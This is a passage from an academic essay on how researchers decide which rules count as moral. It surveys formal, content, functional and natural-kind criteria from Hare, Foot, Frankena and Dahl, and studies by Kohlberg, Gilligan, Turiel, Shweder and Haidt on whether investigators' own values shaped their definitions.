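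The evidence from Mongolia covers both the word and how people judge particular acts, but it comes from different groups of students. Students firmly condemned the unprovoked punch, which suggests that *yos surtakhuun* leaves out much that they take very seriously. But they drew the line in a different place from many Americans. Of the 41 students who read about a schoolgirl eating noodles with her hands, 27 called it wrong, and 18 of those said it would stay wrong whatever an authority or another country thought. Addressing a new professor with the informal "you" drew even more condemnation. Berniūnas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between these breaches of etiquette and the stories about harm and unfairness, but not between etiquette and the stories about disloyalty, disrespect for authority or impurity. So the difference from American usage seems to be more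 than a matter of loose speech.

The studies clearly show that groups apply "moral" and its translations to different things, but not how often they do so because their concepts differ. Premise 2 does not depend on how often this happens. An investigator who follows people's speech will misreport what they treat as moral if their speech is looser than their practice, and will put different things under one heading if their concepts differ.

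She cannot find out which explanation is right by asking more questions that use the word. She has to look at other responses, such as guilt or punishment. Then, as with Jones, she has to decide which of them mark a rule as moral, which is the decision she had turned to people's own usage to avoid.

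## Criteria that do not rely on the word "moral"

An investigator who cannot rely on what people call moral can instead consider how they hold a rule, what the rule is about, or what it does for their group. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers argued about which of these features make a rule a moral one. In 1957, Alasdair MacIntyre described listing the distinctive characteristics of moral utterances as the central task of the moral philosophers of his day. Stich reports that the debate faded in the 1990s without agreement, and suspects that promising new arguments had become hard to find.

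An investigator would not need agreement if she could choose and apply a criterion without consulting her own moral opinions. She would still have to interpret what people say and do, as the third step of Hogan's argument requires, but her values would have little influence.

### How people hold a rule

A formal criterion identifies moral rules by how people hold them, for example as binding on everyone, rather than by what the rules are about. The most influential formal criteria came from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who proposed in the 1950s that moral judgements are universalizable and prescriptive.

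A judgement is universalizable if the rule behind it mentions no particular individual and so applies to anyone who fits its terms, wherever and whenever they live. The terms can be very narrow. Stich notes that a rule for people with four left-handed grandparents would qualify, though a rule for Napoleon would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, a statement is prescriptive if it entails at least one imperative, either alone or together with purely factual statements. Someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to repay the loan" thereby accepts "Let me repay the loan", and will repay it if she can. Hare and others also proposed that a principle is moral for a person only if she treats it as overriding, or more important than any competing consideration.

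These criteria suit descriptive ethics because they let an investigator recognise a morality she finds appalling. Hare imagined a missionary who arrives on an island of cannibals and learns that they have a general word of praise, like the English "good". He calls meek and gentle people good, whereas the islanders use their word for people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. An investigator with Hare's criteria could record scalp-collecting as part of the islanders' morality if they thought anyone in their position ought to do it, acted on that judgement and let nothing else take precedence over it.

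In Hare's example, the missionary and the islanders seem to disagree about who is good. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good", because he thought they could not otherwise disagree. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), who also distance themselves from the example's stereotype of native peoples, reject this inference in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because each may be arguing for a particular use of it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute over the normative question of how best to use the word. If they are right, an investigator may still adopt Hare's criteria, but the missionary's disagreement with the islanders does not prove that they already share them. "Good" is also a broader word than "moral", since one can call a hunter good for his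 aim alone.

Philippa Foot thought that formal criteria for morality were too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she imagined a man who feels bound to clasp his hands three times every hour and who praises other people when they do the same. If he wanted everyone to do it, never missed a turn himself and put it before everything else, the practice would belong to his morality by Hare's criteria. Foot denied that he was making a moral judgement unless he could connect the practice with human good or harm. She compared "good" with pride, arguing that nobody can intelligibly be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless perhaps the person is recovering from a stroke and the movement is an achievement.

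Cases like Foot's could arise in fieldwork. A visitor who knew nothing of Christianity might watch people cross themselves and record a pointless movement of the hand. If she followed Foot, she would rightly ask what they thought was at stake, but she would then have to decide whose idea of good and harm to use. Suppose the hand-clasper says that this keeps the dead at peace. If any benefit he believes in is enough, few rules will fail the test. If only real benefits count, the investigator's own beliefs about what is good for people will determine which rules pass.

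Hare opposed any restriction on what a moral judgement can be about. In *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?* (1972), the British philosopher Mary Midgley quotes his objection that philosophers who restricted morality to one subject might end up with it "neatly displayed for us in a show-case", while passers-by who cared deeply about how to live replied that they did not believe in making moral judgements. Midgley found these passers-by odd. If "moral" referred to effects on human happiness, they would be refusing to think about human happiness, and she suspected that their real objection was to conventional judgements. She thought that the word "moral" mainly marks a certain seriousness, and that we can work out what that seriousness consists in from what we know about suitable objects of moral concern.

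In other respects, Hare's criteria exclude too much. MacIntyre, drawing on Sartre, argued that many moral judgements are not universalizable. A man may decide that he must stay with his sick mother without believing that everyone in his position must do the same. Prescriptivity is hard to reconcile with the case of someone who thinks he ought to stop drinking but does not. Hare first replied that such a person either cannot help himself or uses "ought" in a weakened sense. A historian who accepted this might have to leave out of a sinner's ethics some of the convictions the sinner confessed to betraying. Overridingness raises a similar difficulty, because a starving person who steals potatoes may think the theft both morally wrong and justified. The philosopher Geoffrey Warnock, whom Midgley also quotes, saw no contradiction in ranking other considerations above moral ones.

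Formal criteria also do not clearly separate morality from etiquette. As Foot pointed out in 1972, "Don't make personal remarks" applies to people whatever their aims, just as moral rules do. Hufendiek borrows the example of an English colonist who, thousands of miles from home, still tells "the gentleman" from "the savage" by dress. The colonist seems to universalise a convention. A strict follower of Hare could reply that dress is a moral matter for this colonist, so the example is a counterexample only for someone who already regards dress as a matter of convention.

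An investigator can choose between these formal marks without any moral motive, perhaps because one is easier to ask about in an interview. But some marks have a moral history. Philosophers have proposed that people who break moral rules feel guilt or shame. Hufendiek writes that European thought since the Enlightenment has tended to treat guilt as the response of an autonomous individual and shame as a means of enforcing conformity. She suspects that theorists who make guilt central to morality and leave shame out have absorbed that ideal of autonomy. The investigator who classified Jones's hat rule by asking whether he felt guilty might have got a different answer by asking whether he felt ashamed.

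Hare's criteria became closely connected to a moral theory. In 1963 he imagined a man who both owes money and is owed it. The man cannot sincerely say that he ought to have his debtor imprisoned, because he would then have to accept the prescription that his own creditor imprison him. By 1981 Hare had developed this into an argument that anyone who prescribes universally must give equal weight to everyone's preferences, which is a form of utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hare, many readers doubted that merely prescribing universally could commit anyone to such a definite position. Even if it could, an investigator might use universalizability to identify the islanders' morality without telling them what else it committed them to.

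### What a rule is about

A content criterion identifies moral rules by their subject matter. Stephen Toulmin argued in 1950 that "moral" partly means concerned with social harmony, and Kurt Baier argued in 1958 that moral rules must be "for the good of everyone alike". Frankena proposed a weaker condition than Baier's in 1967, that a code is a morality only if it deals with individuals' relations to others and asks each person to consider how her actions affect at least some other people. She must consider these effects from their point of view, not from that of her own interests or aesthetic enjoyment.

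Hand-clasping for its own sake fails all three tests, but many different moralities pass them. Utilitarians and Kantians both satisfy Frankena's condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gert and Gert hold that everything any society regards as a morality includes a concern to minimise harm to at least some people. Hufendiek thinks that avoiding harm and being fair are relatively uncontroversial values across ethical theories, so a finding about them would not depend much on which theory the researcher favours. The theories disagree about how to rank these values and whether to add others, such as purity or respect for authority.

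Frankena's condition excludes pure egoism, so it matters for the largely egoistic rules that Ladd recorded among the Navajo. Suppose one rule tells a man to help his neighbours because they will then help him. This rule fails the condition because it asks him to consider his effect on them only for the sake of his own interests. The investigator would have to look for other rules that ask him to consider his neighbours for their own sake, and whether the Navajo had a morality would depend on what she found. Under Hare's criteria, she could count even the egoistic rule as moral, provided that the man lived by it and thought everyone should.

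The condition also excludes purely aesthetic or purely religious codes. On some readings, Nietzsche's principles for living are entirely egoistic or aesthetic, which would mean that he did not propose a morality. Nietzsche, who called himself an immoralist, might have agreed. But under this condition, a historian comparing his answer to the question of how to live with the Christian answer would have to leave his out of a history of ethics.

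"Nazi ethics" satisfies Frankena's condition, as Stich notes, because it requires a German to consider how his actions affect other Germans, and Frankena does not require him to consider everybody. It fails Baier's test because Nazi rules were not for the good of everyone alike. Baier's test includes an ideal of impartiality that many people hold as part of their own morality. An investigator who chooses it because she thinks Nazism does not deserve to be called an ethics has let her moral opinion decide what counts as ethics, and she will find it harder to report that some perpetrators believed they were doing their duty. Another investigator might choose the same test for a non-moral reason, such as an interest in how impartial rules arise.

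Content criteria can also conflict. The psychologist Elliot Turiel's experiments on children helped to make harm, justice and rights the standard marks of the moral in his field. He takes an appeal to social coordination as a sign that a rule is conventional, whereas Toulmin took a concern for social harmony as a sign that it is moral. If a villager says that working on a feast day is wrong because it would disrupt village life, Toulmin's criterion supports classing the rule as moral and Turiel's supports classing it as conventional. Further explanation from the villager would not settle the matter. Hufendiek points out that choosing between such criteria resembles choosing between ethical theories, since avoiding harm is central for a follower of Hobbes and equal rights are central for a Kantian.

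### Elucidating a concept and proposing one

Frankena offered his condition mainly as a proposal, not as an account of people's existing concept of morality. The difference affects what counts as a good objection. English speakers talk of "Nazi ethics", which is a serious problem for Baier's test as an account of how people use the word. The test could still survive as a proposal, because ordinary usage would then be only one consideration among several. Hare and some others wanted to capture the existing concept, so they accepted only usage as evidence.

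Frankena and several others, including John Rawls, thought that defining morality was mainly a matter of proposing a concept. Frankena thought that many of his contemporaries avoided such proposals because they believed that philosophers should not make value judgements. He remarked that this belief was itself a value judgement.

In 1958 Frankena wrote that defining "moral judgment" might be part of rethinking and even revising the whole institution of morality, just as defining "scientific judgment" might be part of doing the same for science. Someone who wants to reform how people live has moral reasons to care which codes people call moral. An investigator who only wants to describe how people live may have reasons more like those of a chemist who widens the definition of "acid" because more substances are found to react the same way. Plunkett and Sundell allow for both kinds of reason,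 since they do not think that arguments about which concepts to use must concern practical norms rather than theoretical ones.

We therefore cannot tell from a criterion alone why an investigator chose it. We would learn more by finding out what would make her give it up. If she would abandon Frankena's condition on learning that it groups together rules that people learn, obey and enforce in quite different ways, then she values it for what it helps her explain. If she would keep it anyway, because she thinks a code without concern for others does not deserve to be called moral, then her reason is moral. She may not know which reason is hers until she sees such evidence.

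### What a rule does for a group

A functional criterion identifies moral rules by what they do for a group. The psychologist Joshua Greene describes morality as a set of psychological adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals benefit from cooperation. Jonathan Haidt, also a psychologist, says moral systems consist of values, practices, institutions and evolved mechanisms that together "suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible". Oliver Scott Curry defends the hypothesis that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation and conflict.

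An investigator who uses such a criterion need not rely on people's vocabulary or even their reasons. If the rule about funeral dress keeps families from quarrelling, she can count it as moral even though the mourners do not know it has this effect. She can also compare very different societies. Curry notes that rules about kinship, exchange and resolving conflict appear in virtually all societies, and that many of these rules have precursors in animal behaviour.

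But many other rules also help people cooperate, including the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Gert and Gert doubt that Curry can separate morality from law and other means of coordination. They also object that some moralities are dysfunctional and do not serve the functions that Greene and Haidt describe. For example, a code of vengeance may keep two clans fighting for generations. If Gert and Gert are right that such theorists often have in mind the function morality should serve, then those theorists' definitions of morality include a judgement about what makes a morality good.

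Gert and Gert also suggest a reply. A human heart that fails to pump blood is still a heart, and pumping is still its function. The code of vengeance might likewise belong to a kind of thing that exists because it generally makes cooperation possible, even though this code does not. This reply does not depend on the claim that cooperation is good. But an anatomist can recognise a failed heart by its structure and position before she asks whether it works. Someone who says that the code of vengeance is a failed morality, rather than some other sort of custom, also needs a way to recognise it as a morality that does not rely on function alone, perhaps by its history or the way people hold it.

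Giner-Sorolla and colleagues offer a functional definition, although they do not want to impose it on every study. They think moral systems work to turn people's attention from their immediate individual interests towards other people or their own future. When they compare groups, they call an act "relatively more moral" if it puts a higher level of society, such as the nation, before a lower one, such as a single family, provided that the higher level is "appropriate". In their example, a man from a radical left-wing party in twentieth-century Spain keeps his hat on while the Eucharist passes in a procession. If onlookers condemn him for insulting God and the Church, and not just for being eccentric, they uphold Catholic Spain at the expense of individual freedom. The psychologists class this condemnation as moral whether or not they agree with it.

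The word "appropriate" can easily introduce a value judgement. The man in the hat may think he is standing up for the working class, which is also larger than any individual or family. An investigator who treats the nation as the appropriate level will record the crowd's morality and the man's defiance of it. She can record two conflicting moralities if she instead asks both sides which group they think deserves loyalty. The phrase "relatively more moral" also blurs Frankena's contrasts, because it could mean either that an act belongs more clearly to the moral domain or that it is better.

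### Looking for a natural kind

Investigators could try to discover a criterion instead of choosing one. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that science determines what defines a natural kind such as water or gold. Stich describes how this might work for moral judgement. Psychologists would begin with judgements that intuitively seem to be prototypical moral judgements and look for properties that most of them share and most non-moral judgements lack. If psychological laws made these properties occur together, the cluster would define moral judgement.

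A great advantage of this approach is that evidence can correct the investigator's starting point. People once mistook fool's gold for gold and whales for fish. If moral judgement were a natural kind, an investigator who found it absurd to moralise about funeral dress might likewise learn that the mourners' judgement belonged to the same kind as judgements about theft. Hogan's denial that ethics is a natural kind is therefore important to his argument.

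Supporters of the natural-kind view point out that concepts of obligation, permission and prohibition appear in most cultures. Some also suggest that children have an innate moral grammar, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's claim that children learn a grammar richer than the speech they hear could teach them. But etiquette and law also contain obligations and prohibitions, so the evidence might show only that humans have a natural capacity for rules in general, rather than one for moral rules in particular.

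To show more than this, someone would have to find a cluster of features that reliably occur together in moral judgements. Stich thinks that the features Turiel used do not. In 2015 the philosopher Victor Kumar proposed a different set, in which people regard a moral wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. Stich was not convinced. Studies disagree about whether people treat morality as objective, and people's answers vary with their age and the issue. When Stich wrote, no study had tested Kumar's four features together. He also doubted that seriousness belonged in the cluster, and was willing to bet that most people would think it worse to turn up naked at a grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. Kumar allows exceptions and claims only that the features usually go together, but Stich could not make sense of "usually", since nobody can count all the wrongs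 that people have committed or might commit.

An investigator's moral preferences can affect which examples she starts from. One who starts with hitting and stealing will find that people justify moral judgements by pointing to harm, while one who starts with disrespect for elders may not. If there is a natural kind, the starting examples should not matter much in the end, just as it did not matter which lump of gold a chemist tested first. If there is none, further research will not correct the bias. Hufendiek sees a possible case of this bias in the work of Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who exclude norms of purity and authority from the core of morality, arguing that these became important only in the last few thousand years. She thinks the evidence for this history is thin and the result conveniently favours egalitarian norms.

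The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2016 that nothing unifies moral judgements. Harm to others does not unify them, because many people morally condemn harmless acts of cannibalism or flag-burning, and he did not think any feature of the brain does either. Gert and Gert find both points persuasive and add that helping societies to flourish cannot be the unifying function, because too many obviously non-moral judgements also serve it. Stich expects that what we call moral judgement will turn out to include several natural kinds, in which case researchers might drop the term and study each kind separately. There would then be no fact about whether the Navajo rules were really moral, but philosophers who agreed on their examples could still investigate how such judgements work.

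For an investigator this could be a relief. She could report that people in the second town get angry about a yellow suit at a funeral and think that the family has no power to permit it, and she would lose no information by leaving out the word "moral". But if she were writing a chapter on the town's ethics, she would still have to decide which rules to include. Machery complains that this decision went badly in Patricia Churchland's *Braintrust*, a book about the neuroscience of morality. Churchland declined to define "moral" because its boundaries are fuzzy, and in his view she ended up writing about social behaviour in general, much of which has nothing to do with morality. He answers that a concept with vague boundaries can still have content that we can describe.

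### Dahl's working definition

In *What We Do When We Define Morality*, the psychologist Audun Dahl (2023) wants researchers to state a definition without waiting for anyone to discover a natural kind. He defines morality as "obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness, and justice", together with the reasoning, judgements, emotions and actions that arise from them. The concerns must seem obligatory to the person who has them. She may believe she must always care about others' welfare without believing she must always help them.

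Dahl's main reason for defining morality is that psychologists often leave their definitions unstated. When these differ, theories that seem to be rival explanations of morality are about different things, and no experiment can settle the dispute. He thinks a definition should be technical enough for researchers to apply consistently, and should pick out reasonably common psychological characteristics. It should also distinguish moral concerns from other concerns about how to behave, and researchers should be able to use it without taking a stand on what is right. He does not present his own definition as the only correct one.

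Dahl rejects several alternatives. Following people's use of "moral" might have been a sensible way to begin the science, but he thinks psychology has outgrown it, and he compares the scientific and popular uses of "fish". Counting every judgement of right and wrong as moral would stray too far from what most people mean by morality. Defining morality by its consequences would be unworkable for psychologists, because they might not know whether they had studied a moral phenomenon until long after it occurred. He adds that this is no objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, since consequentialists need not pick out a distinct set of psychological phenomena.

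Machery argued in 2012 that stipulation cannot tell us how moral norms differ from other norms, and that researchers need evidence about how people distinguish them. This conflicts with Dahl's approach less than it seems to, because Dahl stipulates what he will call moral and can then investigate whether people treat those concerns differently from others. He would be mistaken only if he presented the stipulation itself as the result.

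Giner-Sorolla and colleagues replied that most researchers do not need a common definition of morality, although journal editors, encyclopaedists and funding bodies need one to sort research into fields. A psychologist studying whether moral attitudes resist change may do best to let participants say which of their attitudes are moral, whereas one studying disgust may need a different definition. They also fear that Dahl's definition would hide important parts of how people judge character. For example, people regard caring for animals as less obligatory than caring for human beings, yet they tend to think that harming animals reveals more about a person's character than harming people does.

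They also reject the comparison with biology. They recommend studying what people call moral because morality, unlike cells, does not exist outside the mind. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* starts from a similar premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that definitions matter more in psychology. Scientists can observe and manipulate a virus without agreeing on whether it is alive, but nobody can observe a mental construct such as purity independently of how a researcher defines and measures it. Each conclusion seems reasonable for a different kind of study. Someone studying how people use the word "moral" must not replace their usage with her own, while someone comparing concerns across languages must say which concerns she means.

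Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *Dahl's Definition of Morality*, also responded to the proposal, and his earlier example of flag-burning is a useful test of it. Dahl does not find harmless wrongs puzzling, because seeing actual harm to a particular person is only one way to connect an act with the concerns he lists. A widow who thinks burning the flag wrongs dead soldiers could be making a moral judgement in his sense, but her neighbour, who thinks only that the flag is sacred, would not be. The investigator has to find out what each is concerned about, but she does not have to decide whether flag-burning harms anyone.

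Dahl says that psychologists have no special tools for deciding which acts are right, and that his definition does not imply moral relativism. *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, which contains a very similar definition, argues against following people's usage partly because morality could become relativistic, since whatever a group deemed moral would be moral. This is true only when "moral" is contrasted with "non-moral" rather than "immoral", so someone who wants to avoid relativism about right and wrong need not reject following people's usage. The concern may just be that the boundary of the subject would shift from group to group, which is a scientific reason for wanting a fixed definition.

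Dahl's list of welfare, rights, fairness and justice is explicit, but a list that added loyalty and purity would be just as explicit, so clarity does not explain his selection. He could defend the shorter list on scientific grounds if these four concerns developed together in children and affected people's feelings and conduct in similar ways, and if concerns with loyalty and purity worked differently. Turiel had already defined the moral domain by justice, rights and welfare in 1983, and Stich traces Turiel's choice to a theory of how children acquire moral rules.

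## How psychologists' definitions of morality followed their moral theories

Turiel was a student of Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated the psychology of moral judgement in the 1970s and who had firm views about what morality ought to be. Hogan's fourth premise holds that investigators tend to favour the interpretation that fits their own moral preferences. If so, the tendency should be visible in this line of research, because its leading figures published their definitions of morality, argued about them for decades, and sometimes explained why they had chosen them.

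### Kohlberg's six stages

In the 1950s Kohlberg began putting moral dilemmas to 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and the druggist who makes the only promising medicine charges ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, cannot raise the money, so he breaks in and steals the medicine. Kohlberg asked each boy whether Heinz should have done that, and why. Kohlberg scored the boys' reasons rather than their verdicts, as Crain (1985) explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*.

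Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages and held that people pass through them in a fixed order, though many never reach the last ones. A boy at stage 1 says Heinz should not steal because he will go to prison. At stage 2, people reason about what each person stands to gain; at stage 3, about what a good husband would do; and at stage 4, about the need for laws. At stage 5, they appeal to rights and to agreements that a society could revise. At stage 6, they rely on universal principles of justice and look for a decision that Heinz, his wife and the druggist could all accept if none of them knew which of the three they would be.

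Observation can show whether boys' reasons change in this order. It can't show by itself that the later reasons are better, since some predictable changes with age, such as those in eyesight, are for the worse. Kohlberg argued that the later reasons are better in a 1971 essay, "From Is to Ought". In its subtitle he promised to explain how to commit the naturalistic fallacy (roughly, treating facts as if they settled what is good) "and get away with it". According to the theologian Cynthia Crysdale (1987), in *From "Is" to "Ought"*, he argued that moral judgements have certain formal features, such as being impersonal and universalizable, and that only judgements at the most mature stage have them fully, so mature judgements are "more moral" than earlier ones. "Stage 6 is what it means to judge morally," he wrote. He also thought that only principles of justice could be universal in the required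 way, so he put justice at the core of mature morality.

This argument conflates Frankena's two contrasts. A boy who mentions only prison may be thinking about prudence, which would make his reason non-moral. It would not follow that he reasons badly about morality, or that a boy at stage 4 reasons less well than one at stage 6. Kohlberg used one scale to measure both how far an answer was moral rather than non-moral and how good it was.

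Kohlberg was open about his reasons. According to the psychologist Lapsley, the Holocaust deeply affected him, and he saw his theory as a response to the Nazi ethos and to a social science that offered no resources against it. Crysdale quotes him as saying that he began his research with the idea that children everywhere develop towards morality as Western philosophers have conceived it. He also thought that this process differed from learning the "arbitrary" rules of a culture.

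Kohlberg is therefore a strong example for Hogan's premise. But Hogan worried most about unstated preferences that affect a definition, and Kohlberg stated and defended his, so others could attack the argument. The philosopher William Alston objected that a judgement based on a principle of racial destiny can be just as prescriptive as one based on justice. If Alston was right, Kohlberg's formal features could not exclude the outlook Kohlberg most wanted to answer. Crysdale adds that Kohlberg eventually resorted to saying that nobody had proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice, which overlooks the Christian philosophers who put love at the centre of morality.

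Evidence from other countries supported part of Kohlberg's theory. In 1985 the psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found that people generally moved through the stages in Kohlberg's order. Boyes and Walker also concluded, in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory* (1988), that the data met the criteria for a strict model of stages. Kohlberg's commitment to justice could hardly have produced this result on its own, because people in so many places would not have advanced in the same order if his scoring manual had ranked reasons arbitrarily.

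The higher stages applied less well across cultures. Snarey found no stage 5 reasoning in the traditional village societies he reviewed. *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, a textbook page, notes that the highest level puts individual principles above tradition and law, which conflicts with the values of more collectivist cultures. Some village leaders in Papua New Guinea, for example, blamed the whole community for Heinz's theft because nobody had helped him. Snarey argued that the scoring manual missed such principles. A low score might mean that the village leaders had no general principles, or only that theirs differed from Kohlberg's.

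Kohlberg later limited his empirical theory to five stages because there was so little evidence that anyone reached stage 6, and he came to accept that data could not prove his philosophical claims. He still kept stage 6 as an ideal of moral development, which suggests that he valued it for moral reasons as well as scientific ones.

### Gilligan's criticism and Walker's reply

In 1982 the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued that his theory undervalued the way many women think about moral problems. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, she pointed out his reliance on male participants. She described a way of reasoning that emphasises care and responsibility within relationships. Kohlberg could place a woman at stage 3 for worrying about the relationship if she wanted Heinz to talk to the druggist again because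 stealing might send him to prison and leave his wife alone, while a man who discussed the rights of property and life might score higher.

Part of this charge is easy to test, because if the scoring works against women, they should score lower than men. In 1984 Lawrence Walker reviewed about eighty studies of Kohlberg's stages and combined their results in a meta-analysis. Most found no difference between the sexes. The few that found one among adults mostly compared men with women who had less education or lower-status jobs.

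Walker's review is good evidence against a general bias in women's scores, but it does not answer Gilligan's complaint that Kohlberg had left care out of his account of moral maturity. Men and women could score equally well on a test that leaves out part of morality. By 1984 Kohlberg had partly conceded the point and no longer described his theory as an account of all moral reasoning, only of how reasoning about justice develops.

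Gilligan's definition of morality matched her values as closely as Kohlberg's matched his. But she said she had heard the concern with care in women's answers, and someone who listens to such answers for years may come to admire them. A psychologist's values could therefore match her definition because her research changed her values.

### Turiel's questions

Kohlberg thought that young children understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to be punished". Turiel suspected that they already distinguish morality from convention. To show this he needed a way to identify a child's moral judgements, and he took several features from the philosophical debate of the time. The result was the moral/conventional task. The experimenter describes a familiar misdeed, such as one child pushing another off a swing, and asks questions like these:

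1. Was it wrong to push him?
2. Would it be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against pushing?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why is it wrong?

The question about the principal tests whether the child thinks an act would still be wrong if those in charge allowed it (authority independence). The question about other schools tests whether she generalises her judgement to other places. Turiel classes a judgement as moral if, for example, she says that pushing is wrong whatever the principal allows and wherever it happens. He classes a judgement as conventional if she says that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong, but would be fine with the principal's permission or at a school with different customs.

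Turiel expected children to explain moral judgements by mentioning harm, injustice or rights, and conventional ones by mentioning things like custom, authority or punishment. Researchers sometimes also ask how serious an act is, but Turiel's group does not use the answers to classify the act as moral or conventional. Stich notes that their participants thought it was worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser.

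According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children drew Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules by their fourth birthday, often earlier. They treated hitting and stealing as wrong regardless of permission, but not chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name. Kohlberg's theory had predicted otherwise. Turiel's definition did not guarantee this finding, because four-year-olds might have said that pushing was fine if the principal allowed it.

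Turiel's definition of morality did influence which acts the researchers used. They began with misdeeds they considered clearly moral or clearly conventional, and nearly all the moral ones injured someone. They therefore learned that children distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas to school, but not how children would classify an act that angers everyone and injures nobody. The moral and conventional acts also differed in other ways, including how serious they seemed. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker chose moral and conventional misdeeds that children considered equally serious, the children no longer told them apart. They reported this in a 2002 conference paper, and the result would need to be replicated before it could outweigh the many studies supporting Turiel.

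Turiel's choice of harm, justice and rights seems to reflect more than his moral taste. He thought that a child who sees another child cry after a push can work out for herself that pushing is wrong, but has to learn from others when wearing pyjamas is wrong, because that depends on custom. This theory of learning gave him a reason to expect moral judgements to be about harm, whatever his own moral opinions were.

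### Judgements about incest

In 1981 Turiel and two coauthors, including Richard Shweder, who would soon become a leading critic of his work, wrote that the meaning of morality was "something discovered, not stipulated". Turiel's group also revised its definition over time. In 1977 Turiel defined morality only as justice. The group soon added welfare and rights, and more recent versions add fairness and equality.

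In 1991, Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb published a study that tested this openness. They asked American high-school and college students about killing and rape, and also about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many who condemned abortion said that it harmed the unborn child, which fit the definition. A substantial number of students said that incest was wrong, would be wrong in other countries, and would still be wrong if laws or customs permitted it. These answers passed Turiel's formal tests but did not fit the definition, because the students typically did not mention harm, justice or rights. They appealed instead to custom, or to what was psychologically, biologically or religiously normal.

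The researchers acknowledged that they could have classed these judgements as moral but had "not chosen this alternative". They thought that reserving the word "moral" for prototypical cases was more precise, and they wanted to keep the components of people's reasoning separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this makes the restriction look like a choice of terminology. The group had presented its definition as a discovery but kept it despite a counterexample.

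Turiel and his colleagues kept disapproval of incest out of the moral domain. Someone who believes that private acts between consenting adults are nobody else's business would have a moral reason to do this, but they gave no such reason. After some fifteen years of work on a theory that ties moral judgement to harm, they also had scientific grounds to treat an awkward case as non-moral. We can't tell from the record whether moral preference played any part, since attachment to the theory would explain the decision equally well.

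Some researchers' moral opinions are easier to see in how they used their classifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2001 book by Larry Nucci, one of Turiel's closest collaborators, as an example of moving from evidence that a judgement is moral rather than conventional to treating it as true. Frankena's contrasts should prevent this confusion. But the mistake is in how the result is used, and Nucci could have made it with a much broader definition of morality.

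### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller published a large challenge to Turiel in 1987. They interviewed orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man's kicking a sleeping dog as a moral wrong. Other cases described an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow who eats fish two or three times a week.

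The Americans saw nothing wrong with the haircut, the chicken or the fish, but the Indians judged all three seriously wrong. The Indians' answers to further questions suggested that they regarded these wrongs as moral. Shweder and his colleagues found that these Indians treated very few rules as mere conventions. They concluded that Turiel's distinction between morality and convention was much less important outside the West.

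Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians did see harm in these acts. Shweder himself had reported their belief that a son who ate chicken so soon after his father's death would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish, a "hot" food, might arouse the widow's desires and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Turiel and his colleagues argued that both groups thought harm was wrong but disagreed about what is harmful.

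An investigator faces the same choice here as with Hogan's Jones. Shweder thought his Hindu participants had a larger moral domain than Americans, while Turiel thought they shared the Americans' moral domain but differed in their other beliefs. Each man's interpretation suited his own theory. It is much less clear which moral preferences each interpretation suited, because both men could claim to respect the Hindus, Turiel by assuming that they care about the same things as everyone else and Shweder by accepting that they may not.

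The reply also created a risk for Turiel. If psychologists can assume that anyone who condemns an apparently harmless act believes it does hidden harm, no such condemnation can count against his theory. The solution was to ask people whether anyone had been harmed.

### Haidt's harmless stories

In 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias presented 360 people with stories designed to be offensive but harmless. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. In a third, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The participants were adults and children from high and low social classes in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. Porto Alegre was wealthier and more westernised than Recife.

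The researchers asked who, if anyone, had been hurt, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also described one country where people often did the act and another where they never did, and asked whether either custom was bad. If a participant wanted the act stopped or punished and also condemned the custom elsewhere, the researchers took this as a sign that she saw the act as a moral matter.

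People in Recife moralised more than people in Philadelphia, and those in Porto Alegre fell in between. But in all three cities people of lower social class moralised more than people of higher class, and class mattered much more than city. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Among the groups that moralised, being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than thinking it hurt someone.

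The class difference complicates any simple contrast between Western and non-Western morality. Developmental psychologists and anthropologists had already objected to describing whole cultures as uniformly individualist or collectivist, since both ways of thinking occur within the same society. Wainryb, Turiel's co-author on the incest study, discusses this objection in *Moral Development in Culture*. So Haidt's evidence for a wider moral domain also supported a criticism from Turiel's side.

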